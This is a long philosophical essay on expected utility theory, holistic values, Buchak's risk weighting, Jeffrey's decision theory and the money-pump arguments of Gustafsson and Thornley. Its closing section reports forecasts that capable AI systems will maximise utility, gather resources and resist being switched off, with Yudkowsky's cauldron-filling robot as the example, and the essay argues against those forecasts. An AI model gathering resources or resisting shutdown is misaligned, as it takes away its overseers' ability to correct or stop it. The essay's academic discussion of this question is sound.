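People tend to choose the sure sum over the small risk, but the 33% chance over the 34% chance. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever lottery one chooses, and the two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets, so under independence people should choose the same way in both.

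Bradley and Stefánsson attribute the pattern to regret. Winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain than for someone who took the 33% chance and would probably have won nothing anyway.

Buchak has a different explanation. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst result or how widely its results are spread. No single prize has these features, so no utility for a prize can include them. Her theory adds a risk function, r, to a person's utilities and probabilities. For a gamble that gives the better of two prizes with probability p, the formula is

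value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) is p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

Suppose that the agent has this second risk function and that C is worth 0.3 to her and F, the life with only a family, 0.4. A gamble with chance p of W and otherwise N, the life with neither, is worth p². She is therefore indifferent between C and the gamble when p is about 0.55, and between F and the gamble when p is about 0.63. An interviewer who assumed that she maximised expected utility would take these probabilities as her utilities for C and F. Because they add up to more than 1, he would conclude that a calling and a family partly replace each other, when in fact she values having both more than the sum of their separate values.

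Her preferences also violate independence. A coin toss between C and F is worth 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325 to her, the same as a 57% chance of W. If she obeyed independence, her answers for C and F would make the toss as good as a 59% chance. She also prefers the toss to a 40% chance of W, which is worth 0.16 to her, whereas an agent with the same utilities in the original example had to choose the 40% chance. Buchak's theory explains how someone could want to be sure of getting at least one of the two without valuing both any less.

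But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the theory cannot explain a preference for tossing a coin for the kidney, because the risk-weighted value of a gamble never exceeds the value of its best prize. For the same reason, it cannot explain why a life might be worth less to someone who won it in a gamble.

### A family staked on a coin

Now suppose the agent is neutral about the spread of possible outcomes, but values a life less if she won it by gambling what she already had. W is worth 1 to her if she gets it without gambling and 0.75 if she wins it in a gamble. N is worth 0 either way.

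A gamble with chance p of W and otherwise N is now worth 0.75p. She is indifferent between this gamble and C when 0.75p = 0.3, so she gives a probability of 0.4, although C is still worth 0.3 to her. She gives 0.53 for F.

| | Her utility | Answer if gambling spoils W | Answer if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Left for the combination | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.18 |

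She gave the answers in the middle column because she cares about having a calling and a family together, and also about how she came to have them. An interviewer who took those answers as utilities would overlook how much her ideal includes and think that she had almost no holistic values.

Her preferences violate independence if we describe the prize only as W. Let H be a life with a family and an absorbing hobby, worth 0.8 to her however she gets it. She prefers W to H. But she prefers a 50% chance of H to a 50% chance of W, with N as the alternative in both gambles, because the first gamble is worth 0.4 to her and the second only 0.375.

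She would also refuse to stake H on a 99.9999% chance of W, since even winning would give her only 0.75. She would give up H for W at once if no gamble were involved, so she doesn't give absolute priority to anything in H, though an interviewer could easily think she did.

McCord and de Neufville's remedy for bias can help here. It replaces the sure thing with a second gamble. If winning C in a gamble reduces its value by the same proportion as it does for W, a 50% chance of C is worth 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125. A 15% chance of W is worth the same, and doubling 15% gives the correct utility, 0.3. But if gambling spoils only W, she will answer 20%, and the interviewer will get 0.4 again.

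Another approach is to ask her about lotteries she does not choose to enter. If she only minds staking one good thing on another, a family that came to her by luck may be as good as any other. She could say which of two such lotteries she would prefer, and her answer for C would be 0.3. This would not work if she minds luck itself.

A chance of disaster can also make a prize better. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a mountaineer who does not want to die but sees little point in a climb without danger. She wants enough risk to require courage, but not so much that the climb would be foolish. They argue that she does not value risk only as a way of getting excitement or pride. She would value a simulated climb much less, they say, even if it were just as exciting, and she is proud only because she thinks facing real risks is worthwhile.

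For someone like her, the value of success depends on the odds. The agent's loss from gambling might vary with the odds in a similar way, since a one-in-a-million risk of N might hardly spoil W. No single correction would then turn her answers into utilities.

### Writing the history into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility theory usually reply that these examples leave out part of the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors count any fact that matters to the decision-maker as part of the outcome. A life with both a calling and a family, won in a gamble, is then a different outcome from W. If we call this outcome G and give it a utility of 0.75, a 40% chance of G, with N otherwise, is worth 0.3, the same as C. The agent's preference for a 50% chance of H over a 50% chance of G no longer violates independence, because she also prefers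 H to G.

The same method works for the kidney if "Ann gets it after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Ann simply gets it". It works for Allais's lotteries if "nothing, when I could have had £2,400 for certain" is worse than "nothing".

If we may draw such distinctions freely, however, every set of choices maximises some utility function. Suppose someone accepts a 40% chance of W when the organiser rolls a red die but refuses it when the die is blue. We could say that winning a family with a red die is a better outcome than winning one with a blue die, and her choices would then satisfy all the axioms.

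Broome accepts the method but restricts it. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, Diamond's preference is consistent with the theory because fairness justifies a preference, but the person with the dice has inconsistent preferences because the colour of a die does not. Broome's test is stricter than Carlsmith's, which requires only that the person care about the difference, so a sincere concern about red dice would pass.

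The agent probably passes Broome's test, because it seems reasonable to mind having risked a family for gain. But somebody has to judge whether it is reasonable before using the theory to check whether she is consistent. Many people like expected utility theory because they can apply it without judging what a person should want, and Broome's restriction requires some of those judgements.

Bradley and Stefánsson also object that calling one outcome fair and the other unfair leaves out what makes the first one fair, which is that Bob could have received the kidney if the coin had landed differently. They add that Broome needs one new property for the kidney and another for Allais's lotteries, although both preferences depend on what could have happened.

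### Lotteries that cannot exist

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every lottery over the outcomes. Suppose W now means a life that has both a calling and a family and that she did not win by gambling. Then one of those lotteries is a 40% chance of winning a life that she did not win by gambling. Nobody could offer her this lottery, and it is hard to see how she could have a preference about it.

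Expected utility theory already requires preferences about some strange gambles. Broome gives the example of a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Coins cannot affect the weather, so to rank this gamble, a person has to imagine the world working differently. She can do that, but she cannot imagine a gamble on a life that is never gambled, because that is a contradiction.

This makes it harder to say what the agent's utility of 0.3 for C means. The usual definition uses a gamble between W and N, but any such gamble really gives her G instead of W. C has a utility of 0.4 on a scale with G and N at the ends.

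We can sometimes recover the original figure indirectly. Suppose there is a possible life B that is better than W, and she is indifferent between keeping W and staking it on an 80% chance of B (otherwise N). If she is also indifferent between keeping C and staking it on a 24% chance of B (otherwise N), C is worth 0.24/0.8 = 0.3 of what W is worth. Both gambles are possible because W and C appear only as sure things. But B must be equally good whether she staked W or C to get it. If she would feel worse about having staked W, the gambles have different prizes and the calculation fails.

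Wedgwood explains why this kind of problem is so damaging to the proof. He divides the axioms into three groups. The first requires only that a person prefers some things to others. *Coherence axioms*, such as transitivity and independence, require her preferences to fit together. *Structure axioms* require that the lotteries form a rich enough collection and that she has preferences over all of it. The proof needs both coherence and structure axioms, but maximising expected utility guarantees only that she obeys the former, not the latter.

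The structure axioms assume that the same outcome can occur in any lottery, whether as a sure thing or as one of several prizes. Wedgwood borrows an example from Broome, a choice between careers in the army and the church. Someone might find both acceptable, but rule out the army career once an identical one with better pay becomes available. A defender of the axioms could say that "the army when only the church is available" and "the army when a better-paid army career is available" are different options. But an option defined by the choice it belongs to cannot appear in any other choice, so most of the lotteries in the theorem do not exist.

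Rewriting W therefore moves the agent's problem from the coherence axioms to the structure axioms. She violates independence under the thin description, which is supposed to be a kind of incoherence. The full description makes her preferences coherent, but the theorem then requires her to rank lotteries that cannot exist, and it would be odd to call her irrational for failing to do so.

A realist about utility can still say that she wants W more than three times as much as C, but a formalist may have no preferences left to summarise. Wedgwood points out that it does not help to require only that her preferences could be extended to a complete set, because the lotteries needed for the extension do not exist.

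### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that does not need such lotteries. In his theory, people have preferences between *propositions*, such as "I go for a swim with friends". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. A proposition can come true in different ways, and its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

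Des(A or B) = (P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The swim, for example, might or might not give the swimmer cramp. How much she wants to swim depends on how bad cramp would be and how likely she thinks it is. Nobody has to imagine a coin toss that causes cramp, because the theory uses the probabilities she already assigns. Cramp, in turn, might or might not lead to drowning. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides further in this way, so the theory has no final outcomes.

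Jeffrey's theory replaces independence with an *averaging* axiom, under which an agent who prefers A to B ranks "A or B" between them. This axiom is much weaker because it does not require preferences about mixing A and B in every proportion. The agent can consider "I have a calling and a family" and "I have both, having won them in a gamble" without ranking an impossible lottery.

But we can then infer less about her utilities from her preferences. Suppose she thinks the four lives are equally likely. The table shows her original utilities and probabilities, then a second set that produces the same preferences between all propositions about which life she will have.

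| Life | Utility | Probability | Second utility | Second probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 25% | 1 | 35.1% |
| F | 0.4 | 25% | 0.57 | 24.6% |
| C | 0.3 | 25% | 0.46 | 22.8% |
| N | 0 | 25% | 0 | 17.5% |

With the first set, "C or F" has a desirability of 0.35 and "W or N" has 0.5. With the second set, the figures are about 0.52 and 0.67, so "W or N" still ranks higher, but the desirabilities of C and F now add up to 1.03, slightly more than that of W. These preferences therefore do not settle whether she values a calling and a family more together than apart. Comparing "W or N" with "C or F" is a fair test of this when both offer even chances, but in the second set W is twice as likely as N.

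We could reject the second set if we knew her probabilities from another source, such as a coin she believes to be fair. Broome notes that this extra freedom disappears if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Jeffrey's theory has a separate problem as a guide to action. Broome describes twins who think alike and must each choose to act nice or nasty. Each twin does better by acting nasty whatever the other does, getting 7 instead of 5 if the other acts nice, and 1 instead of 0 if the other acts nasty. But if you are one of the twins, your acting nice is evidence that the other will too, so the theory ranks acting nice higher. Most people think this confuses evidence with causes. Broome replies that the theory still works as an account of how good a prospect is, because you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice.

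### What might have been

Jeffrey's theory alone does not justify tossing a coin for the kidney. If the toss only means "Ann gets it or Bob gets it", its desirability is an average of the desirabilities of those two outcomes, so it cannot be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend the theory to *counterfactuals*, propositions about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

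They compare two situations in which the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. In the first, Ann would have received it on tails, while in the second, Bob would have received it either way. Someone who cares about fairness can give the first a desirability of 1 and the second 0.8, and do the same with the patients reversed. The toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0.8. This satisfies Jeffrey's averaging axiom, because the desirability of the toss is the average of the desirabilities of two situations in which the other patient had a chance. Stefánsson (2015) calls the underlying view *modal consequentialism*, which holds that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened.

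The agent's preferences fit this account well. G is a life in which she has a calling and a family but would have had neither if the gamble had gone the other way. This description explains why G is worth less than W, which the label "won by gambling" does not. It also applies to other gambles. If she minds having risked ending up with neither, then W should lose less of its value in a gamble whose other prize is F, since she would have kept her family either way. If W loses just as much, she is wrong about what she minds.

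Stefánsson and Bradley relate such preferences to a principle they call *Chance Neutrality*. Under this principle, once we know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. They show that if someone accepts this principle and also believes things to the degree that their known chances warrant, she must value a lottery at the average of its prizes:

1. In Jeffrey's theory, a lottery's desirability is an average over its results. Each result includes the fact that it had a certain chance.
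2. By Chance Neutrality, we can drop that fact and use the desirability of the prize alone.
3. If her beliefs match the chances, we can use the chances as the weights.

The agent fails at the second step, because winning W at 40% is worth 0.75 to her and W alone is worth 1. Stefánsson and Bradley think such failures can be rational, since people should match their beliefs to known chances but need not value lotteries at the average of their prizes. They support the second claim with a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that whenever someone has less than $300,000, she turns down a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125. If she does so only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Many people would refuse the first bet, but almost all of them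 would take the second.

Rabin's result makes it doubtful that the utility of prizes can explain every refusal to gamble. It does not show that people value chances for their own sake, because Buchak's risk function could also explain the first refusal. Stefánsson and Bradley stress that rejecting Chance Neutrality is not the same as rejecting independence.

Bradley and Stefánsson also question Samuelson's defence of independence. They distinguish two claims. The first is that only what actually happens matters. The second is that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first, for instance by caring a little about what Ann would have received and a little about what Bob would have received, but not about how the two combine. Samuelson's observation that only one result occurs supports the first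 claim, but it supports the second only with further assumptions about counterfactuals, which decision theorists usually leave unstated.

In their framework, the second claim also implies that we could never infer what would happen on one supposition from what would happen on another. Few people would accept this. If a prize is in exactly one of two boxes and I learn that I would win by opening the left one, I know that I would lose by opening the right one. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rational people need not maximise expected utility. A defender could reply that the theory was only ever meant for ordinary prizes, not for every counterfactual.

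Adding counterfactuals avoids impossible lotteries, but it does not by itself limit what someone may care about. A person could value her family more if she would have lost it on a different roll of a blue die than if the die had been red. The axioms allow this, so we still need something like Broome's judgement about which differences are worth caring about.

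## Coherence arguments applied to holistic values

The agent might admit that her preferences break one of the axioms, because she cannot rank C, the life with only a calling, against F, the life with only a family, or because she refuses any chance of betraying her family. Defenders of coherence arguments try to show, without asking her to find the axioms plausible, that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* plan, which is worse than some other available plan in a respect she cares about and better in none.

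### The hospital budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a popular version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. His example is Robert, the hospital manager from Tetlock's experiment on taboo trade-offs, who has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three lives, $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save about a hundred, and a $1 million liver for Johnny would save one. If Robert cares only about saving as many lives as he can, he must spend as though each life had the same price.

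Suppose that one ward spends $1 million for each life it saves and another spends $10 million. If Robert moves $10 million from the second ward to the first, the second saves one patient fewer and the first saves ten more, so nine more people live. He can keep moving money until the last life saved costs about the same everywhere. An observer could then name a price per life, say $500,000, and find that Robert took every option that saved lives for less and refused every option that cost more.

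Yudkowsky notes that this does not prove Robert has a price in mind, or that he cares about money at all. If Robert takes everything below $500,000 a life, refuses everything above $600,000 and has no options in between, any price in that range fits his choices. He may also have to refuse a large item despite its low price per life, since he cannot spend $200 million to save 100,000 lives, even at $2,000 each.

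In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky adds that people who get angry at putting a price on lives are ruling out using money efficiently to save lives. *A humane solution was never intended* objects that the question in the talk did not specify that the other spending would save anyone. This is a fair defence of the people who got angry, since they may have thought they were choosing between saving a child and paying salaries. The objection doesn't affect the argument, because every option in the argument saves lives by stipulation.

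Robert could also value some lives more than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges.

These examples require goods that can be counted and moved. Suppose a cook with two kitchens wants a balance of apples and oranges in each. The first kitchen has eight apples and one orange, so he gives a trader three apples for an orange. The second has eight oranges and one apple, so he gives another trader three oranges for an apple. No single exchange rate explains both trades. If he could have carried fruit between the kitchens, the trades were wasteful, because swapping three apples for three oranges between the kitchens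 would have left both with more fruit. If the kitchens are in different countries and he can't move fruit between them, he has wasted nothing. Coherence requires a consistent exchange rate only across decisions that draw on the same stock.

The agent will live only one of the four possible lives, so she cannot take some of the family from F and add it to C. A family also has no fixed value for her, because it adds 0.4 to a life without a calling and 0.7 to a life with one.

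But a version of the hospital argument can still apply, because she can count chances of W, the life with both. Suppose every plan open to her leads to either W or N, the life with neither. She pays $10,000 for a training course that raises her chance of W by one percentage point, instead of spending the same amount on a move to another city that would raise it by three. If she avoids this kind of waste, an observer can work out what she will pay for a percentage point, as with Robert and his lives. This holds even if she values W only as a whole, because the argument treats W as a single unit. However, the argument does not determine how she should rank C against F.

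### A measuring stick for utility

In all these cases, money or fruit is what some writers call a *measuring stick of utility*. It adds up across decisions, so paying a dollar twice means paying two dollars, and having more of it is better if everything else stays the same. An agent need not want money for its own sake, and each extra dollar can matter less than the one before.

Without a measuring stick, it is hard to say what is wrong with going round in circles. If someone swaps a mushroom pizza for pineapple, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and each swap is free, she ends up with the pizza she started with. If each swap costs a dollar, she has lost three dollars. Then either she has no utility function over pizzas, or more money is not better for her. (She might have a utility function over something else, such as the history of her swaps.)

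We don't yet know how to recognise a measuring stick where we don't already have one. If someone gave us a complete description of an unfamiliar world, we would have to identify its resources before we could tell whether anyone there was wasting them.

Gustafsson's argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires only a *souring* of an option, rather than a general resource. A souring is a version of the option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and the same in every other. Even a souring can be hard to find for a holistic ideal, because changing one thing may change the whole. For example, a friendship in which one friend has paid the other $20 to stay is a different kind of friendship, so it differs from the original in more than the $20.

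Most people with holistic values still care about some things outside their ideal, so the coherence argument can at least begin. If the agent loses $20 down a drain or spends half an hour in traffic, her life gets slightly worse, but her calling and her family mean as much to her as before. Someone whose ideal governed every hour and every possession, as a monk's might, could have nothing outside it to use as a measuring stick.

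### Paying to be left alone

The simplest money pumps exploit circular preferences. Gustafsson imagines a man in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. He holds a contract for the full professorship. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean lets him swap it for the assistant professorship, then the associate one, then the full one again. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

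Anyone who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the man's contract alone. If the man refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship.

The man reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would swap the full professorship for the assistant one. Knowing this, he would accept the associate professorship at the second offer, because he prefers it to the assistant one. So if he refuses to pay now, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so his foresight leads him to pay. Gustafsson shows that he could lose more than $1 million in a longer series of offers.

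### From C+ to F to C

Gaps in an agent's preferences are harder to exploit than circular preferences. Suppose the agent prefers C+, which is C with a slightly better salary, to C, but has no preference between F and either of them. Chang suggested a pump for preferences like these in 1997. The agent plans to live C+, and someone offers her F instead. She has no preference, so she may accept. If she is then offered C in place of F, she may accept for the same reason. She now has C, although she could have kept C+.

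If she had been indifferent between C+ and F, she would have preferred F to C and refused the second swap. With a gap, her preferences allow her to make both swaps, but she could also refuse both without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump like this *non-forcing* and agrees that it is a poor way to make money. The exploiter may give her F for C+, and she may then keep F.

She could protect herself by refusing the first swap, which might lead to C and cannot lead to anything she prefers to C+. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent must take this precaution. He then designs a series of offers that uses it against her. Let C− be C with a slightly worse salary, and let F+ be F with a slightly better one. She begins with C+ and knows that the following offers will come in order until she accepts one:

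| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| First | C | accepts |
| Second | C− | may accept or refuse |
| Third | F+ | accepts |
| Fourth | F | may accept or refuse |
| None accepted | C+ | |

We can work backwards again. At the fourth offer, she might take F or keep C+, because she prefers neither. At the third, refusing F+ might leave her with F, which is worse than F+, or with C+, which she does not prefer to F+, so a cautious agent takes F+. At the second, she is in effect choosing between C− and F+ and might take either. At the first, refusing C might leave her with C−, which is worse than C, or with F+, which she does not prefer to C. So she takes C, although she could have kept C+ by refusing every offer.

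The argument relies on *decision-tree separability*, Gustafsson's name for the principle that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, not on what the agent has already passed up.

He also answers Wedgwood's complaint that no finite mind could have a preference about every pair of options. Completeness requires only that a person would reach a ranking if she compared two options, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing the answers. This is more help to someone who adds up separate scores than to a holist who judges every whole afresh, because the holist may have no procedure that would reach a ranking for each pair.

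### A policy about past refusals

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can keep the gaps in her preferences and still avoid such losses if she never chooses an option she prefers less than one she has already turned down.

The policy stops the simple pump. Once the agent has given up C+ for F, she may not take C, so she stays with F. The policy also stops the pump built from Gustafsson's four offers. If she refuses C, she may not take C−, and if she refuses F+, she may not take F. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, because she will end up with either F+ or C+.

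Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences. It could do so only by ruling out an option and leaving her with only worse ones. By transitivity, everything still open to her would then be worse than an option she had turned down. But she would not have turned that option down if she had known what was coming.

This proof assumes that she knows in advance which offers she will receive and can predict what she will do. Suppose instead that she turns down F+ in favour of C, and her employer unexpectedly goes out of business. She can now have F or N. Taken literally, the policy forbids both, because she prefers F+ to either of them. The policy therefore needs an exception for surprises, which are common. To follow it, she also has to remember everything she has refused.

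The policy can also fail when the offers come in a different order. Suppose she has C, and someone offers her F for it, with a promise to offer C+ for F afterwards. If she refuses the first swap, she will have C when she could have had C+. The policy allows this because she has not yet turned down C+. Another proposed rule has the same problem. It represents her preferences with a set of utility functions and has her refuse any swap that lowers her utility on at least one of them. This would keep her from trading C+ for F in the original pump, but here it also keeps her from reaching C+, because some of the functions rank C above F.

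Some critics conclude that an agent in this position should complete her preferences, and would even pay a little to do so. If she decided in favour of callings, she would get C+ wherever she now gets C, and something she likes no less wherever she now gets F. But an agent who understands this also understands that she can plan to get C+ without ranking C against F. She needs a rule that takes account of future choices as well as past ones, and excludes any plan whose result is worse than another plan's.

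### Whether the gaps still make a difference

If the policy made the agent choose exactly as though her preferences were complete, she would have little reason to insist on the gaps in them. Within a single series of offers, the policy comes close to doing this. When she gives up C+ for F and then refuses C, she acts like someone who ranks F at least as high as C+ and above C.

Over a lifetime, each refusal further restricts what she may choose. Suppose she once took C over F+. Without the policy, she might later take F over C+. No complete ranking could explain both choices. The first requires C to be at least as good as F+, and therefore better than F. The second requires F to be at least as good as C+, and therefore better than C. Under the policy, she may not take F after refusing F+, so this conflict never arises. As she remembers more of her past refusals, her choices look more like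 those of someone with a complete ranking.

Even so, her behaviour differs from a utility maximiser's. If she has made no earlier choices, she may take either F or C, but if she has already given up C+, she must take F. A utility function over the lives alone cannot make the same choice depend on what she refused earlier. She also remains free to settle each gap in either direction when it first comes up, and a slightly better salary may not sway her. These differences may be small when there is only one gap, but a holist who cannot rank most of 1,024 wholes may have hundreds of thousands.

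In online comments, Gustafsson objects that the policy gives her no reason to follow it. By the time she chooses between F and C, C+ is no longer available, and F is not better than C. He accepts that she can remember refusing C+, but argues that the refusal is a sunk cost and should not matter to her. He classifies the policy as a form of *resolute choice*, in which a person sticks to a plan that her present preferences do not favour. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot justify the policy on its own, because complete preferences would avoid them too.

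If the policy and completeness both avoid the pumps, the pumps alone cannot show that she must have complete preferences. The dispute is then about decision-tree separability, which a holist may have grounds to question. She already thinks that the value of part of a life can depend on the rest of it, so she may think that a life in which she gave up a better-paid calling and got nothing for it is slightly worse than the same life without that episode. If so, she has a reason to keep F.

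Gustafsson would not accept this reason. He counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them, a test close to Broome's, and he thinks it irrational to care whether one could have kept something better. The money pump does not prove this last claim, which is about what people should value.

### Pumps for the other axioms

Yudkowsky illustrates a money pump for independence with a version of Allais's problem. A switch can be set to A, which gives $1 million for certain, or B, which gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The player gets the chosen option only after winning a coin toss. Before the toss, the choice is therefore between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and many people prefer the second. After a lucky toss, many prefer the certain million. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny to move the switch from A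 to B before the toss, and another penny to move it back after winning.

Like the first version of the dean's scheme, this works only against a short-sighted player, because one who foresees the second payment can leave the switch alone. Gustafsson gives a separate money pump against Allais's preferences, which he says requires only fairly weak assumptions.

The switch argument does not work against the agent for whom gambling spoils a life. She prefers W to H, a life with a family and an absorbing hobby, but prefers a 50% chance of H to a 50% chance of W. Suppose the switch is set to W and she pays a penny to change it to H. If she wins the toss, she does not want to change it back, because a W won by gambling would be worth 0.75 to her, and H is worth 0.8. She breaks the axiom only if the description of the prizes omits something she cares about, and she loses nothing by breaking it.

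Continuity is even harder to defend in this way, and Gustafsson says he can find only an argument that is almost a money pump. The agent who gives absolute priority to avoiding betrayal shows why. Her ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so she can pick the best plan at the start and will still want to follow it at each later step. She may sacrifice a great deal for a tiny reduction in the chance of betrayal, but she never ends up with something she prefers less than what she could have had.

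Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, but his argument against circular preferences does not. So if the money pump for completeness fails, his arguments require only that an agent with incomplete preferences avoid circular ones, which an agent whose preferences follow a set of utility functions already does. Someone might still find money pumps for the other axioms that work without completeness.

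### What the theorems take for granted

Money pumps are arguments with debatable premises, but writers on AI have often said that theorems establish the same conclusion. Thornley mainly argues that no such theorem exists. None of the usual candidates shows that agents who do not maximise expected utility will follow dominated plans.

| Result | What it starts from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | preferences over lotteries that meet the axioms | the preferences have a utility function |
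| Savage | preferences over acts that meet similar axioms | the preferences have a utility function and probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | readiness to bet at one's own odds | beliefs that are not probabilities lead to sure losses |
| Complete class theorem | a score for every result | every undominated policy maximises an expected score |

Savage's theorem improves on von Neumann and Morgenstern's by not taking the probabilities as given. A person's preferences between acts, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it, reveal both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. This matters for choices about a calling or a family, where the odds are rarely known. But Savage also assumes that she has a complete ranking of the acts, and his theorem is not about dominated plans.

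Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they apply to beliefs, and the agent's trouble with C and F does not come from her probabilities. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. He is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. He values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples.

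Yudkowsky says that the demonstrations in his essay are not proofs, and that the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*. The theorem concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated if no other does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance.

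Suppose the agent does not know whether the local economy will grow. She has three options:

| Option | If it grows | If it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Start a business | W, scoring 1 | N, scoring 0 |
| Settle down now | F, scoring 0.4 | F, scoring 0.4 |
| Take a post abroad | C, scoring 0.3 | C, scoring 0.3 |

Starting a business is best if the chance of growth is above 40%, and settling down is best if it is below 40%. No probability makes the post abroad best, because settling down scores higher whether or not there is growth. So anyone who avoids dominated options acts as though she had some probability in mind.

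The general proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different circumstances. Undominated policies lie on the outer edge of the set of available points. A flat surface can touch the set at any point on that edge, and the surface's slope gives the probabilities.

All of this requires the scores. If the agent cannot rank C against F, we have no single number to put in each cell, and the post abroad is not dominated. The theorem derives probabilities for someone who already has utilities, so it is of little use when the utilities are in doubt. One critic of Thornley proposes to supply the missing step with a money pump, in which the agent swaps options she cannot rank in whichever direction completes a cycle of trades. But the policy about past refusals blocks that pump.

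### Valuing whole histories

An agent who goes from C+ to F to C may not agree that she has lost anything. Perhaps she is glad she seriously considered a family before committing to her calling, and thinks that was worth the lower salary. If she cares about how her life unfolds as well as where it ends, comparing C+ with C leaves out part of what she values.

This defence is reasonable in her case, but we could defend anyone this way. For any pattern of behaviour, we can give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it fits the pattern, and 0 otherwise. Whoever follows the pattern then gets an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. By this standard, the man who pays the dean $60 maximises expected utility, and so does a rock, if the pattern is sitting still. If an agent may value any history, then any behaviour can be coherent, and we cannot predict anything about what an agent will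 do just from knowing that it is coherent.

Yudkowsky discusses a mild form of this defence, in which a player in Allais's problem says that he values the feeling of certainty during the minute before the result. Yudkowsky accepts that the player may value this feeling, but doubts that one minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. He thinks that someone who says it is has usually found an excuse for his first reaction. The agent's appeal to her history is probably also an excuse if she would have praised her detour through F no matter what she gave up for it. But if she would have refused the detour had it meant giving up twice as much, she is weighing the history against other things, and we can begin to find out how much it is worth to her.

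Defenders of coherence arguments have a more general reply. Most of us are interested in agents that bring about particular results, not in rocks, and almost any result takes money, energy or time. An agent that wastes these will achieve less, whatever its goal. So we can expect effective agents to spend their resources consistently, and we can learn about their goals from how they spend them.

Coherence arguments also apply to people with holistic values. Someone who wants to preserve a culture needs land, teachers and money, and if she pays twice as much as she has to for one school, she cannot open another. Her spending shows how much she will give up for a better chance of success, but not necessarily a separate value for each part of the culture, since the value of a school may depend on whether anyone still speaks the language at home.

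It also doesn't have to reveal a complete ranking. In the representation with a set of utility functions, the agent would give up C for F if she also received something worth 0.3 to her, and would give up F for C on the same terms. For anything less, she might refuse both swaps. To an observer, this gap looks like the one between a dealer's buying and selling prices. It does not make her turn down large gains, and refusing small ones is not necessarily wasteful. The reply from resources is therefore good evidence that effective agents avoid obvious waste, but much weaker evidence that they have an exact indifference probability for everything.

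### Forecasts about advanced AI

Coherence arguments have received so much attention because people use them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a sufficiently capable system will avoid dominated plans and therefore act as though it maximised expected utility, and that maximisers tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. In MIRI's talk, Yudkowsky imagines a robot that assigns a utility of 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one. The robot keeps pouring in water because more water always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

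Even if Gustafsson's conclusion were correct, it would not be enough to support this forecast. He argues about what rationality requires, which does not depend on whether anyone will ever meet a devious dean. The forecast depends heavily on this, because training can remove only those mistakes that show up in training or harm the system. A system that never faces Gustafsson's four offers is under no pressure to fill the gaps they exploit. Designers might also leave gaps on purpose, as Wang (2025) and Benavoli et al. (2025) proposed.

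The forecast about the robot also assumes that it values a state of the world. A robot that cared about filling the cauldron the way its owner asked, and about stopping when told, would value a kind of history, meaning a sequence of events. It could put down the bucket when told and still be coherent. Whether real systems will have goals about states of the world depends on how people train them and for what purpose, which coherence theorems don't determine.

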